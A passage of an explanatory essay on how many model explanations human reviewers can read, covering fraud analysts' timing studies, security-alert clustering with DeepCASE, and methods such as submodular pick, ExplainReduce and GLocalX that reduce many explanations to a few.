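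An extra 10 seconds per payment means an analyst decides on 449 payments in a six-hour day instead of 567, or 21% fewer. With LIME, the drop is about 10%. A manager who pays for that time and sees no better decisions has a good reason to switch the explanations off.

For 610 payments a day, SHAP would add about 1.7 hours of work, or 34 minutes for each of the three analysts. That would not yet overload them, because the whole queue would take about 8 hours of their combined time, and they have 18 hours if each has six hours free. If the retailer had asked people to read an explanation for all 4,100 payments, the explanations alone would have added more than 11 hours a day.

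The measured added time is also well below the 30 seconds per explanation used in the earlier examples. At 10 seconds each, 2,000 explanations add 5.6 hours of work instead of 16.7. The measured time already accounts for any investigation that the explanation saved, and it comes from practised readers looking at six short lines.

The analysts could save as much time by reviewing a fifth fewer payments. That may be the better target, because 85% of the payments they reviewed were legitimate. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime.

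### Placebo explanations and confidence

Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random. The other listed features that could not be relevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

Without the penalty, the analysts took 49.1 seconds with the random features and 52.6 with the irrelevant ones, at least as long as with the real explanations. Regret was 9.0% and 9.7% respectively, about the same as in the other conditions. If the content of the real explanations had been helping the analysts decide, replacing it with nonsense should have made their decisions worse or sent more payments to the senior colleague, but it did neither. It looks as if the analysts took longer because they had one more thing to look at, whatever it contained.

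They could tell the difference. They rated the quality of their information much lower with the placebos than with the payment details alone, even though they still had those details and the score. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with only the details and 24% when they also had the score. Adding real explanations raised this by more than ten percentage points, while with placebos it was about the same as with the score alone.

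So the analysts felt surer when an explanation looked sensible, but they did not make better decisions. Their added confidence did not lead them to escalate less either, as the escalation rate was slightly higher with real explanations than with the score. A company that evaluated explanations by asking its analysts whether they helped would probably have kept the explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the order of the explanations may be why SHAP took longer than the random features in the reported times (67.3 seconds against 56.3). The analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, by which time they might have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. The corrected times don't really support this, because they are almost equal (48.1 and 49.1 seconds) and the whole gap in the reported times comes from escalations. The analysts may still have stopped using the explanations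 while continuing to glance at them. In any case, time spent is a poor measure of how much people use explanations. In the online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who made their first choice in under two seconds were about as accurate as those who took more than twenty.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The first experiment appears to show that explanations made the analysts faster, and the second that they made the same analysts slower. Most of this difference arises because Jesus and colleagues compared explanations with payment details alone, while Amarasinghe and colleagues compared them with payment details plus the score. Only the second comparison is relevant to a company that already shows its analysts a score.

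Against that baseline, neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier work found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score was not significant. The results of the two experiments are therefore closer than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply.

The experiments do differ in how the score affected accuracy, which fell by 11 percentage points in the first and rose by almost 6 in the second. The fraud rate probably explains much of this difference. In both experiments, analysts approved more payments once they could see the score, which tends to raise accuracy when 85% of payments are legitimate but not when half are fraudulent.

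The time that explanations added also differed between the experiments. For SHAP and TreeInterpreter, it was close to zero in the first and about 10 seconds in the second. LIME was more consistent, at 5.7 and 4.0 seconds, but it added the most time of the three methods in the first experiment and the least in the second. With three people, I would trust the rough range of added time, from about zero to ten seconds, much more than the order of the methods.

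The order of the conditions is a further weakness. In both experiments the analysts saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, so any effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the information. Practice could account for part of the time that the score seemed to save. It could also have made the later cases with explanations quicker, in which case explanations add more time than was measured. But analysts may also read a new display more slowly than they would after a month. The share of payments they approved rose through the second experiment, from 72% in the first condition to about 86% with the placebos, which suggests that their habits were changing. They also received no feedback on their decisions, which they said was an important difference from their normal work.

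### Newer experiments with professional reviewers

A larger experiment from the same company, Feedzai, avoids the problem of order by assigning the type of explanation at random. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, covering card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Some cases had no explanation. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, so the results provide limited evidence about professionals despite the number of reviews.

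They compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when calculating the score without it (for example, zero, the average, or values from similar cases). Depending on the version, typical decision times were either unchanged or up to 16% longer than without an explanation. For a 38-second decision, the increase is at most 6 seconds, somewhat less than in the 2022 experiment. The display was also shorter, with four features instead of six, plus a few automatically written reasons.

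No version reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. That goes a little beyond the evidence. Direct evidence of automation bias would be people accepting more wrong scores when shown an explanation, and accuracy did not measurably fall. The result does confirm that confidence is a bad measure of whether explanations work.

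People also became much faster as they reviewed more cases, which adds to the concern about practice effects in the earlier experiments. Explanations that concentrated on a few features did not seem clearer to people or make them more confident, so shortening each explanation may not make it easier to use.

In some jobs, the time spent reading explanations hardly matters. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency using a tool that ranks past offences by how likely it is that the same person committed them. Five coloured cells beside each offence show how much each feature contributed to its rank. Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked at these features, though they often checked the predictions against a separate table of the offenders' behaviour. The full ranking can run to millions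 of rows, but the analysts saw only the top 20, which is close to how they normally work. A session on one such list typically took 75 to 120 minutes. Woodhams and colleagues did not time the work without explanations, but a few seconds of reading per offence would be a small part of the session.

### What the analysts asked for instead

When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three fraud analysts afterwards, the analysts asked for more context rather than fewer explanations. They wanted to see, for example, how the highlighted features related to past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust the explanations. They also wanted the software to use the explanations to rearrange the screen and point them to the relevant information. Adding context would give the analysts more to read, but rearranging the screen might give them less, because the explanation would no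 longer be a separate item.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the second idea in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each, in three formats and in varying order. One format showed only the post, another added the general policy rule the post supposedly broke, and the third marked the offending words in the post and labelled them, for example as the target of the abuse or as a dehumanising comparison.

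The general rule made no difference to speed, and 92% of the moderators said they ignored it or looked at it only when in doubt. The marked words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average, with no loss of accuracy. Over six hours, a moderator could judge about 1,290 posts instead of 1,190. The overload argument fails in this case because more explanations mean less work.

The saving depends on explanations that software could not yet produce reliably. Calabrese and colleagues took theirs from a dataset that people had annotated, edited some of them by hand, and deliberately introduced errors in 20% of the cases. The best automatic system they knew of had an F1 score of only 53%. The marked words also explained why a post broke the rules, which is what the moderator has to decide. SHAP and LIME explain why a model gave a payment its score, so the fraud analyst still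 has to work out whether the payment is fraudulent.

Some current work in banking is moving towards longer explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Much like the retailer's queue, it limits the number of explanations, computing them only for accounts above an alert threshold or for a chosen number at the top of the ranking. For each of these accounts, a language model turns the ten most influential of 280 features into a written account for the analyst. Ten features in prose will probably take longer to read than six coloured lines, and a bank can measure the difference by timing its analysts on similar alerts with and without the text.

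## Security alerts reviewed in groups

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Software sends the centre's analysts an alert whenever it detects something suspicious, such as a download from an unfamiliar server, and they decide whether to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. By comparison, about one in seven of the payments that the fraud analysts reviewed was fraudulent.

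The queues are also very long. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in one week from a single detection tool on one company's network, all from six rules. In a 2019 Cisco survey cited in *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022), 41% of 3,540 organisations received more than 10,000 alerts a day. Analysts investigated only about half of the alerts.

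If 0.01% of alerts belong to attacks, a queue of 10,000 contains one such alert. Reading an explanation for every alert, at 30 seconds each, would take 83 hours, or a full day for 14 analysts with six free hours each. Even a model that catches 99% of attack alerts and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones would produce about 100 false alarms for the one real alert.

Alert fatigue occurs when analysts receive so many alerts that they stop responding to them properly. According to Ndichu and colleagues, tired analysts skim the queue, relying too heavily on severity scores, or write blanket rules that hide whole types of alert. Attackers can exploit the resulting gaps.

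### Explaining alerts one at a time

Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the time an investigation takes by hand by the time it takes with AI, to check whether AI help such as an explanation saves an analyst time overall. The time with AI includes waiting for the software, checking its output, switching between tools and finishing the investigation. Suppose an alert takes 300 seconds by hand. If the software shortens the investigation to 210 seconds but adds 10 seconds of waiting, 60 of checking and 20 of switching, the ratio is 1 and the analyst has saved no time.

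*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which information people consulted for earlier alerts and suggests what to look at for a new one. It also shows SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen non-experts were 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster when they received suggestions once per alert than when they received none. Results were mixed when the participants and the software exchanged suggestions over several rounds. The assistant had learned from simulated analysts. The experiment also tested the selection of information together with the explanations, so some or all of the speed-up may have come from having less to search through.

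Working analysts made little use of a more conventional tool. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added SHAP explanations to the software of 11 analysts at a large company to show why a model classified a file as malicious or benign. Over 79 days, the analysts promoted 17 of 2,834 logged alerts for further investigation. They opened an older kind of explanation for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and a SHAP explanation for two of the eight promoted afterwards. The published counts do not cover the other 2,817 alerts, and there are too few cases to tell whether explanations changed the time taken.

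The number of explanations probably did not discourage the analysts from using them. The model raised only about 36 alerts a day, so reading every explanation would have taken about 18 minutes at 30 seconds each, although the analysts also had alerts from other sources. Nyre-Yu and colleagues give more practical reasons. The explanations were in a separate program from the main dashboard, and some analysts had missed the training. The analysts also seemed to trust the model already, and they had information that was easier to use, including the suspicious file itself. Detectors often gave conflicting results for a file, and working out how one of them reached its result was an inefficient way to resolve the conflict. The people who maintained the model were more interested in the explanations, but they wanted to see the model's confidence, which the tool did not show.

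Ndichu and colleagues list similar barriers across the field: poor integration with other tools, explanations that do not match the concepts analysts use, and delays during live investigations. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, add that products from different vendors can give analysts conflicting or redundant results. Explaining each product's output separately would give analysts even more to read. Direct evidence on these problems is limited because researchers rarely test explanations on users. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, found user studies in only 14% of the cases they reviewed.

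### Labelling a cluster once

Van Ede and colleagues built DeepCASE, which groups security alerts that occurred in similar circumstances so that an analyst can judge a few from each group and apply the decision to the rest.

The circumstances are the earlier alerts on the same machine, up to ten from the previous day. A neural network gives each one an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted list to predict the type of the current alert. Nobody needs this prediction, since the alert has already happened, but training the network to predict well makes the weights informative. It can do so only if it puts weight on the earlier alerts that tend to precede this type.

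When the network gives the actual alert a low probability, the software keeps the rest of the network fixed and searches for the weights that would have made that alert most likely. If the probability is still too low, the software passes the alert to an analyst.

For the remaining alerts, the software adds up the weights by type of earlier alert and compares the totals. The distance between two alerts x and y is

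d(x, y) = Σᵢ | xᵢ − yᵢ |

where i runs over the types. Take three machines that each contact an outside server at regular intervals, which may mean that malware is reporting to its owner. (The weights are illustrative.) On machine A, the network puts 0.5 on a program with compressed code, 0.3 on a download with an untrusted certificate and 0.2 on a link to a newly registered website. On machine B the weights are 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, so the distance from A is 0.04. On machine C they are 0.3 on the certificate and 0.7 on a remote-desktop connection, so the distance from A is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4. DeepCASE links alerts that are no more than 0.1 apart, which puts A and B together but not C.

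A cluster needs at least five alerts. Van Ede and colleagues suggest that the analyst read ten from each cluster and give the whole cluster the highest risk level she finds. The software then gives that label to later alerts that match the cluster, and sends the analyst any that match no cluster. Unlike Infologic's subgroups, the clusters aren't defined by a condition she can read, so she relies on the software to determine which alerts belong to each one.

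### How much reading the clusters saved

Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million alerts from 20 organisations over five months. No analysts took part. The researchers simulated an analyst's decisions using the alerts' existing risk levels, some of which came from security staff.

In the first month, the software placed 94.5% of two million alerts in 1,642 clusters. Reading ten from each cluster meant reading 16,420 alerts. Another 110,900 fitted no cluster, which brought the total to about 127,300, a reduction of 93.6%. Nearly nine-tenths of these were outside the clusters. In the following months, the software labelled 86.7% of alerts automatically, and the overall reduction was 90.5%, which still left roughly 280 alerts per organisation per day.

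The 90.5% reduction holds only if analysts would otherwise have read every alert. However, 7.8 million of the 10.5 million alerts were background information that an existing triage system had not selected as likely attacks. The calculation also treats every automatic label as requiring no work, although about 164,000 of those labels were "high" or "attack", which an analyst would presumably have to check. Counting these as work lowers the reduction to about 88%. Only a tenth of these alerts really belonged to either level.

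A much simpler method, showing repeats of the same alert only once a day, reduced the workload by 87.8%. But it underestimated the risk of 1.34% of alerts, whereas DeepCASE did so for 47 of the 6.1 million it labelled automatically, or less than 0.001%. That percentage overstates DeepCASE's accuracy, because 5.4 million of those alerts were already at the lowest risk level and could not be underestimated. Among the roughly 35,000 alerts of medium risk or above, DeepCASE underestimated 44, about one in 800. This rate is still low, and it is a better argument for DeepCASE than the reduction in workload.

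### DeepCASE on an untuned queue

Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts collected from an educational institution over about five weeks. None of the alerts came from a successful attack, so they replayed ten recorded attacks on the network data, which produced 616 more alerts. Attack alerts were about 170 times rarer than in van Ede and colleagues' data, partly because Teuwen and colleagues counted only successful attacks.

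The researchers also studied tuning, the common practice of switching off detection rules that produce mostly noise. They repeated the test five times at each of three levels of tuning. In the table, the alerts left for analysts are those that DeepCASE either could not classify or flagged as attacks. The figures are averages and do not include the work of labelling clusters.

| Detection rules | Alerts tested | Left for analysts | Attack alerts recognised | Attack alerts unclassified | Attack alerts labelled harmless |
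|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.4 million | 104,900 | 2 | 610 | 3 |
| Light tuning | 3.4 million | 193,500 | 3 | 606 | 7 |
| Moderate tuning | 218,300 | 24,500 | 334 | 281 | 0 |
| Heavy tuning | 78,700 | 12,300 | 441 | 174 | 0 |

With untuned rules, DeepCASE removed 99.5% of the alerts, a larger reduction than in the original test, but it recognised almost none of the attacks and returned nearly all the attack alerts to the analysts unclassified. This is much safer than classifying them as harmless. It also made the attack alerts easier to find, because their share rose from about one in 31,500 alerts to one in 170. The analysts would still have had to find them among about 3,500 alerts a day without help from the clusters.

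The clusters contained the repetitive, harmless majority of alerts, while the attacks were among the alerts that people have to read one at a time. A large reduction in workload therefore does not show that a system can identify attacks. Individual explanations would be most useful for the alerts left outside the clusters.

Heavy tuning alone left 78,700 alerts, fewer than DeepCASE alone left, and kept all the attack alerts. Together they left 12,300. Light tuning, however, nearly doubled the number that DeepCASE left for analysts. Tuning can also miss attacks, because rules that are switched off cannot detect them, and replaying ten attacks is a limited test of this risk.

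Teuwen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the change in the balance of harmless and attack alerts. To test this, they deleted harmless alerts at random until the balance matched that of heavy tuning, and DeepCASE then recognised 447 attack alerts, about as many as with the tuned rules. The deletions also made the data less varied, which may have helped. The results probably overstate DeepCASE's performance, because the researchers copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data to give it examples to learn from.

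### Whether attention weights are explanations

The network in DeepCASE learns to predict which type of alert will come next, not which alerts are dangerous. A high attention weight on the untrusted certificate therefore means that the certificate helped to predict the current alert. Nadeem and colleagues count attention among the methods for explaining models, and van Ede and colleagues present the weights as insight into why DeepCASE treats alerts as it does, but the weights don't explain an alert's risk level. That level comes from the analyst who labelled the cluster. The software dismisses a later alert because it resembles alerts she has already judged harmless.

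The software sometimes searches for weights that would have led to the right prediction and replaces the network's original weights with them. The analyst then sees how the network could have predicted the alert, rather than how it processed the events originally. The new weights may be useful for grouping, but it is doubtful that they accurately explain the original prediction. Van Ede and colleagues measured how much this search raised the network's confidence, which does not show whether the weights make sense to a person.

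Teuwen and colleagues had an expert from the security centre rate how relevant each earlier alert was to each attack alert, then calculated the cosine similarity between these ratings and DeepCASE's weights. With untuned rules, about a quarter of the weightings were identical to the expert's, but around 30% had a similarity of 0.25 or less. Agreement generally improved with tuning.

It is hard to say how bad this is, because a second expert, who rated 11% of the cases, did not always agree with the first. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed with each other about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert. In their figures, the experts seem to have agreed with each other somewhat more than that, giving identical ratings in about 40% of cases. The experts had the most trouble when none of the earlier alerts seemed relevant. DeepCASE cannot represent this situation well,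 because its weights must add up to 1 even if none of the earlier alerts matter.

### A real attack in a harmless cluster

An analyst's mistake can affect more alerts when she reviews them in clusters than when she reviews them one at a time. If she wrongly labels a cluster harmless, the software applies that label to every later alert that matches, and nobody sees those alerts.

Her chance of avoiding this depends on the sample. If a cluster has N alerts, of which h are at the highest risk level, the chance that a sample of k includes at least one of the h is

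P = 1 − C(N − h, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k alerts from N. With a single attack in the cluster, this is simply k/N. In the first month of van Ede and colleagues' data, 238 clusters contained more than one risk level, and these had 2,604 alerts on average. Ten samples from a cluster of that size would find a lone attack 0.4% of the time.

The actual clusters were usually easier. Van Ede and colleagues calculate that ten samples would be enough to label a mixed cluster correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 95% for 95 samples and 99% for 262. They put the overall confidence at 97.8%, because most clusters had only one risk level and could not be mislabelled. Even so, about 37 clusters would receive too low a label in that month. About half of the mixed clusters combined only neighbouring levels, such as low and medium, so many of these errors would be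 mild.

One of the 47 underestimated alerts was the first detection of a backdoor called Bladabindi, a program that gives an attacker access to a machine. DeepCASE labelled it as background information. Van Ede and colleagues report that when DeepCASE underestimated part of an attack, it always flagged at least one earlier or later step of the same attack. This gives analysts another chance to catch the attack if the flagged step comes early enough to act on.

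Ndichu and colleagues cite an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach in 2024. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and takes a minute to read an alert, one such breach costs as much as reading 4.88 million alerts. By its own measure, DeepCASE saved about 6.4 million readings across the 20 organisations in the last four months of the test. One average breach that analysts would have stopped without DeepCASE would cancel about three-quarters of that saving. Few missed alerts lead to a breach, but the true saving was also smaller than 6.4 million readings, because analysts would never have read most of those alerts.

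One alternative is to rank alerts instead of discarding them. Uetz and colleagues tested a ranking method that needs no training and uses rules a person can read. For example, it treats an alert as more serious if several different detection rules have fired on the same machine within a short time. Across eight datasets, the method ranked an attack alert above a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. In a queue of 10,000 alerts, about 800 harmless alerts would on average come before an attack alert, instead of 2,800.

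The ranking system scores individual alerts rather than whole machines, because an analyst who learns that a machine is risky still has to go through its alerts to find out why. DeepCASE avoids that work by having her read only a sample of the alerts, so she may miss the one that matters. With a ranking, she can still miss that alert if she runs out of time, but it stays in the queue, and its score can rise if the attacker triggers other rules on the same machine.

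## Choosing a few explanations to stand for many

DeepCASE and Infologic's SplitSD4X both reduce reading by sorting cases into groups. Another approach is to compute the local explanations and then pick a few for people to read. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this in 2016, in the paper that introduced LIME. They defined a person's budget, B, as the number of explanations she is willing to look at, and designed a method called submodular pick to choose which B explanations to show.

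Submodular pick starts with a table that has a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of case i. The importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so a feature that matters in many cases scores higher. The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. The software builds the set one explanation at a time, always adding the one that raises this total most. Once the set includes an explanation based on income and debt, another with the same two features adds nothing to the total, so the software instead adds one that includes time in the job.

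To test whether this helps people judge a model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of web pages about religion, because it relied on clues such as message headers and authors' names. The other, trained without many of these clues, was right on 88.6% of the messages and 69.0% of the web pages. Anyone judging by the messages alone would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online saw explanations for six documents and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. They were right much more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were chosen at random.

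Six explanations can show a developer that a model relies on message headers, even if they fit none of the other documents. An analyst needs an explanation for the case in front of her, and submodular pick does not check whether any of the six fits it, because its coverage measure counts features instead of cases.

Researchers still use the idea of a budget. *L2GTX* (2026) describes a method that selects B representative time series and merges their explanations into a summary for each class. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) presents a greedy search for a short explanation, in terms of object parts, that covers an image model's predictions on a whole dataset.

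### Explanations that also fit other cases

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, look for explanations that can replace others. They started from SLISEMAP, an earlier method that places cases with similar local explanations close together on a map. They found that they could usually swap a case's surrogate for a neighbour's with almost no loss of fidelity, which suggests that most of the explanations are redundant.

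This premise depends on the black box changing smoothly from case to case, which it sometimes doesn't. ExplainReduce doesn't take it for granted, though. The software tries every surrogate on every case and records how far its prediction is from the black box's. The results form a loss matrix, with entries

Lᵢⱼ = ℓ( gᵢ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ )

where gᵢ is the i-th surrogate, xⱼ is the j-th case, ŷⱼ is the black box's output for that case, and ℓ measures the error. An explanation covers a case if the error is no greater than a tolerance ε. For a set S of explanations and n cases, coverage is then

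C(S, ε) = (number of cases j for which the smallest Lᵢⱼ with i in S is at most ε) / n

Here is an illustrative loss matrix for three explanations and six loan applicants. Each entry is the difference between the surrogate's score and the bank model's score.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
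| Explanation B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Explanation C | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, A covers cases 1 to 3, B covers 4 to 6, and C covers 2 to 5. ExplainReduce only chooses among existing surrogates, whereas SplitSD4X fits a new one to each subgroup.

A low error at a single point is a weak test of an explanation. Suppose one surrogate is 0.24 + 0.06 × income and another is 0.60 − 0.06 × income, with income in units of £10,000. For an applicant who earns £30,000, both give 0.42, so both cover her if that is the bank's score. But a higher income would raise her score under the first surrogate and lower it under the second. The more surrogates the software can choose from, the more likely one is to match a score by chance.

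Seppäläinen and colleagues partly address this by measuring instability, the average error when the explanation chosen for a case predicts the black box's output for that case's five nearest neighbours. A surrogate with the wrong slope will usually predict those outputs poorly. But they report instability only afterwards, and the software does not use it when choosing explanations.

### The greedy search and its guarantee

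The user sets k, the number of explanations she wants. Checking every possible set is impractical, since there are about 255 billion ways to choose five explanations from 500. ExplainReduce instead takes the explanation that covers the most cases, then the one that covers the most of the remaining cases, until it has k. Choosing five from 500 this way takes only 2,490 evaluations.

In the example, a greedy search with two picks takes C first, because C covers four cases and the others cover three each. The second pick then adds only case 1 (if it is A) or case 6 (if it is B), so the search covers five of the six cases. Picking A and B would have covered all six.

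Greedy search can't do much worse than this. Let OPT be the number of cases that the best set of k explanations covers, and suppose the software's picks so far cover G. The explanations in the best set would together cover at least OPT − G of the remaining cases, so at least one of them would cover (OPT − G)/k or more. The software takes the explanation with the largest gain, so it gains at least that many. Each pick therefore reduces the gap between G and OPT to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size. After k picks,

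greedy coverage ≥ [ 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ ] × best coverage ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best coverage

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.632. For two picks the bound is 75% of the best coverage, and the example reached 83%. For five picks it is 67%. The argument works because an explanation never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and it gives submodular pick its name and the same guarantee.

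The guarantee is relative to the best set available, which may be poor. If the best five explanations together cover only 70% of cases, the guaranteed coverage is 47%.

In practice, the greedy search comes much closer to the best set than the bound guarantees. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared greedy and exact searches on samples of 100 LIME explanations from each of four datasets, keeping the samples small enough for the exact search to be feasible. With five explanations chosen, greedy coverage averaged 78% to 86%, which was 97% to 99% of the best possible. Even the best sets left 13% to 20% of cases uncovered. A better search could gain only a percentage point or two, so covering more cases would take more explanations, better ones or a looser tolerance.

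The software can also choose explanations to minimise the average error, or to balance the two aims by maximising

λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × (share of the baseline error removed)

where the baseline is the error before any picks and λ is usually 0.5. The same bound applies to the reduction in error, but there it promises less. If the baseline error is 1.0 and the best set would reduce it to 0.1, the greedy set could still have an error of 0.43, more than four times as large. The greedy sets did do noticeably worse here on the cases used for choosing them, with average errors 1.25 to 2.1 times the best possible. On new cases the difference was 20% or less.

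### Whether five explanations are enough

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets, which ranged from about 2,000 to 266,000 cases. For six of them, the task was to predict a number, such as air quality, life expectancy, the resale price of a car or a gas turbine's emissions. For the other six, it was to predict a category, such as whether an email is spam or whether a customer will leave a phone company. The black-box models included random forests, neural networks and several other types.

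For numbers, the error was the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the black box's. For categories it was the squared Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities p and q:

½ Σ ( √pᵢ − √qᵢ )²

If the black box gives an email a 90% chance of being spam and the surrogate gives it 80%, the distance is 0.01. If the surrogate gives it 40%, the distance is about 0.16.

The experiments typically started with 500 local explanations from methods such as LIME, SHAP and SLISEMAP, then reduced them to smaller sets of various sizes. In tests on new cases, each case received the explanation assigned to the most similar case in the original data. In most datasets, about five explanations had an error on new cases close to that of all 500, and sometimes lower. Using more than five hardly reduced the error. All three versions of the greedy search did better than a random choice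 of explanations, and the versions that took error into account did best.

Five explanations can do better than the 500 they came from. One likely reason is that a surrogate fitted around one case reflects some of that case's peculiarities and applies them to new cases nearby. A surrogate that has already worked for a hundred cases is more likely to work for a new one.

The 500 starting explanations were only a sample of those the software could have computed. Larger samples improved the results very little, so a company with 100,000 cases would not have to compute an explanation for every case before choosing a few. This saves computing time, which matters for slow methods like LIME.

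Seppäläinen and colleagues report error on new cases, but they report coverage only for the cases from which they chose the explanations, so it is unclear how many future cases five explanations would cover. Coverage also depends heavily on the error tolerance, ε. Their default is the 30th percentile of the black box's errors on its training data, and the error on new cases barely changed when they varied this between the 10th and 50th percentiles. That is reassuring about the choice of explanations, but a looser tolerance still raises coverage without improving any explanation.

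The clearest failure is on the Adult dataset, where a model uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A single linear equation for everyone had a lower error on new cases than even the full set of local explanations, though it covered only about 60% of the original cases, fewer than the reduced sets did. A company in this position should still at least try one global surrogate before it computes hundreds of local ones.

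ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick and two other reduction methods in nearly every comparison. It took seconds, while those two other methods took hundreds or thousands. The comparison is less informative when the explanations are if-then rules instead of equations, because the rules predicted the black box's outputs so poorly that every method could match the full set with only a few of them.

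Seppäläinen and colleagues also note as a limitation that the method ignores where in the data each explanation applies. The cases assigned to one explanation may be scattered, so an analyst has to rely on the software to match new cases to explanations, as she does with DeepCASE's clusters. The software gives each new case the explanation of the most similar old case, so its matches are only as good as its measure of similarity.

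### What to tell the person whose case is uncovered

Suppose the greedy search has picked C and A, and the applicant in case 6 asks why the bank refused her. ExplainReduce assigns every case to the chosen explanation with the lowest error, even if that error exceeds the tolerance, so she gets C. If the bank's model gave her 0.42 and C is 0.25 too high, C's equation gives her 0.67. The bank's threshold is 0.50, so it would be explaining her refusal with an equation that would have approved her.

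The bank can easily avoid this because the loss matrix already contains the error for her case. If that error exceeds the tolerance, software could withhold the shared explanation and compute a separate one for her. It could do the same for new applicants by running the five surrogates and comparing their scores with the model's.

An analyst would spend most of their reading time on these exceptions. If five explanations leave 14% to 22% of 2,000 cases uncovered, as the greedy search did in the small test, 280 to 440 cases need their own explanations. At 30 seconds each, these take 2.3 to 3.7 hours to read, compared with two and a half minutes for the shared five. The total is still much less than the 16.7 hours needed to read a separate explanation for every case.

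The uncovered cases may also be the ones most worth reading, like the attack alerts that DeepCASE left unclassified. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest that a case could be an outlier if none of the chosen explanations fits it. In lending, these cases may be people with uncommon circumstances, such as recent immigrants with no credit history. A greedy search chooses explanations by how many cases they add, so it tends to leave small groups until last. A bank that reports 85% coverage should check whether coverage is much lower for some groups of applicants.

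### Merging rules instead of picking them

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021), one of the slower methods in the comparison, rewrites explanations instead of selecting them. It starts with one if-then rule per case and repeatedly merges the rules that apply to the most similar sets of cases. When two rules lead to the same outcome, it loosens their conditions. For instance, "deny if aged 50 or over and an office clerk" and "deny if aged 40 or over" become "deny if aged 40 or over". When rules conflict, it keeps the more faithful one and narrows the other so that they overlap less. It accepts a merge only if the result balances fidelity and simplicity better. At the end, it discards the least faithful rules.

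On COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, GLocalX merged 1,515 rules into six that matched a random forest's predictions in 86% of cases. The full set matched only 66%, because rules that work for one defendant and similar ones are often wrong for others. However, an ordinary decision tree with 30 rules, built without local explanations, matched 89%.

The six published rules also show why a short list is useful. Three of them apply only to people whom a broader rule on the list already covers with the same outcome, so a reader could nearly manage with the other three, though the narrower rules can still matter when rules conflict. The outcomes also appear to be reversed. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, and another predicts that people with fewer than two prior offences and little time in prison will reoffend. Yet Setzu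 and colleagues report that the people covered by the "will reoffend" rules had 9.9 prior offences on average. A reader can spot such a problem much more easily in six rules than in 1,515.

If none of the rules applies to someone, GLocalX predicts the most common outcome but gives no reason for that prediction.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a similar approach to if-then rules, which combines local rules about a language model's judgements into a single graph.

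### Averaging the explanations

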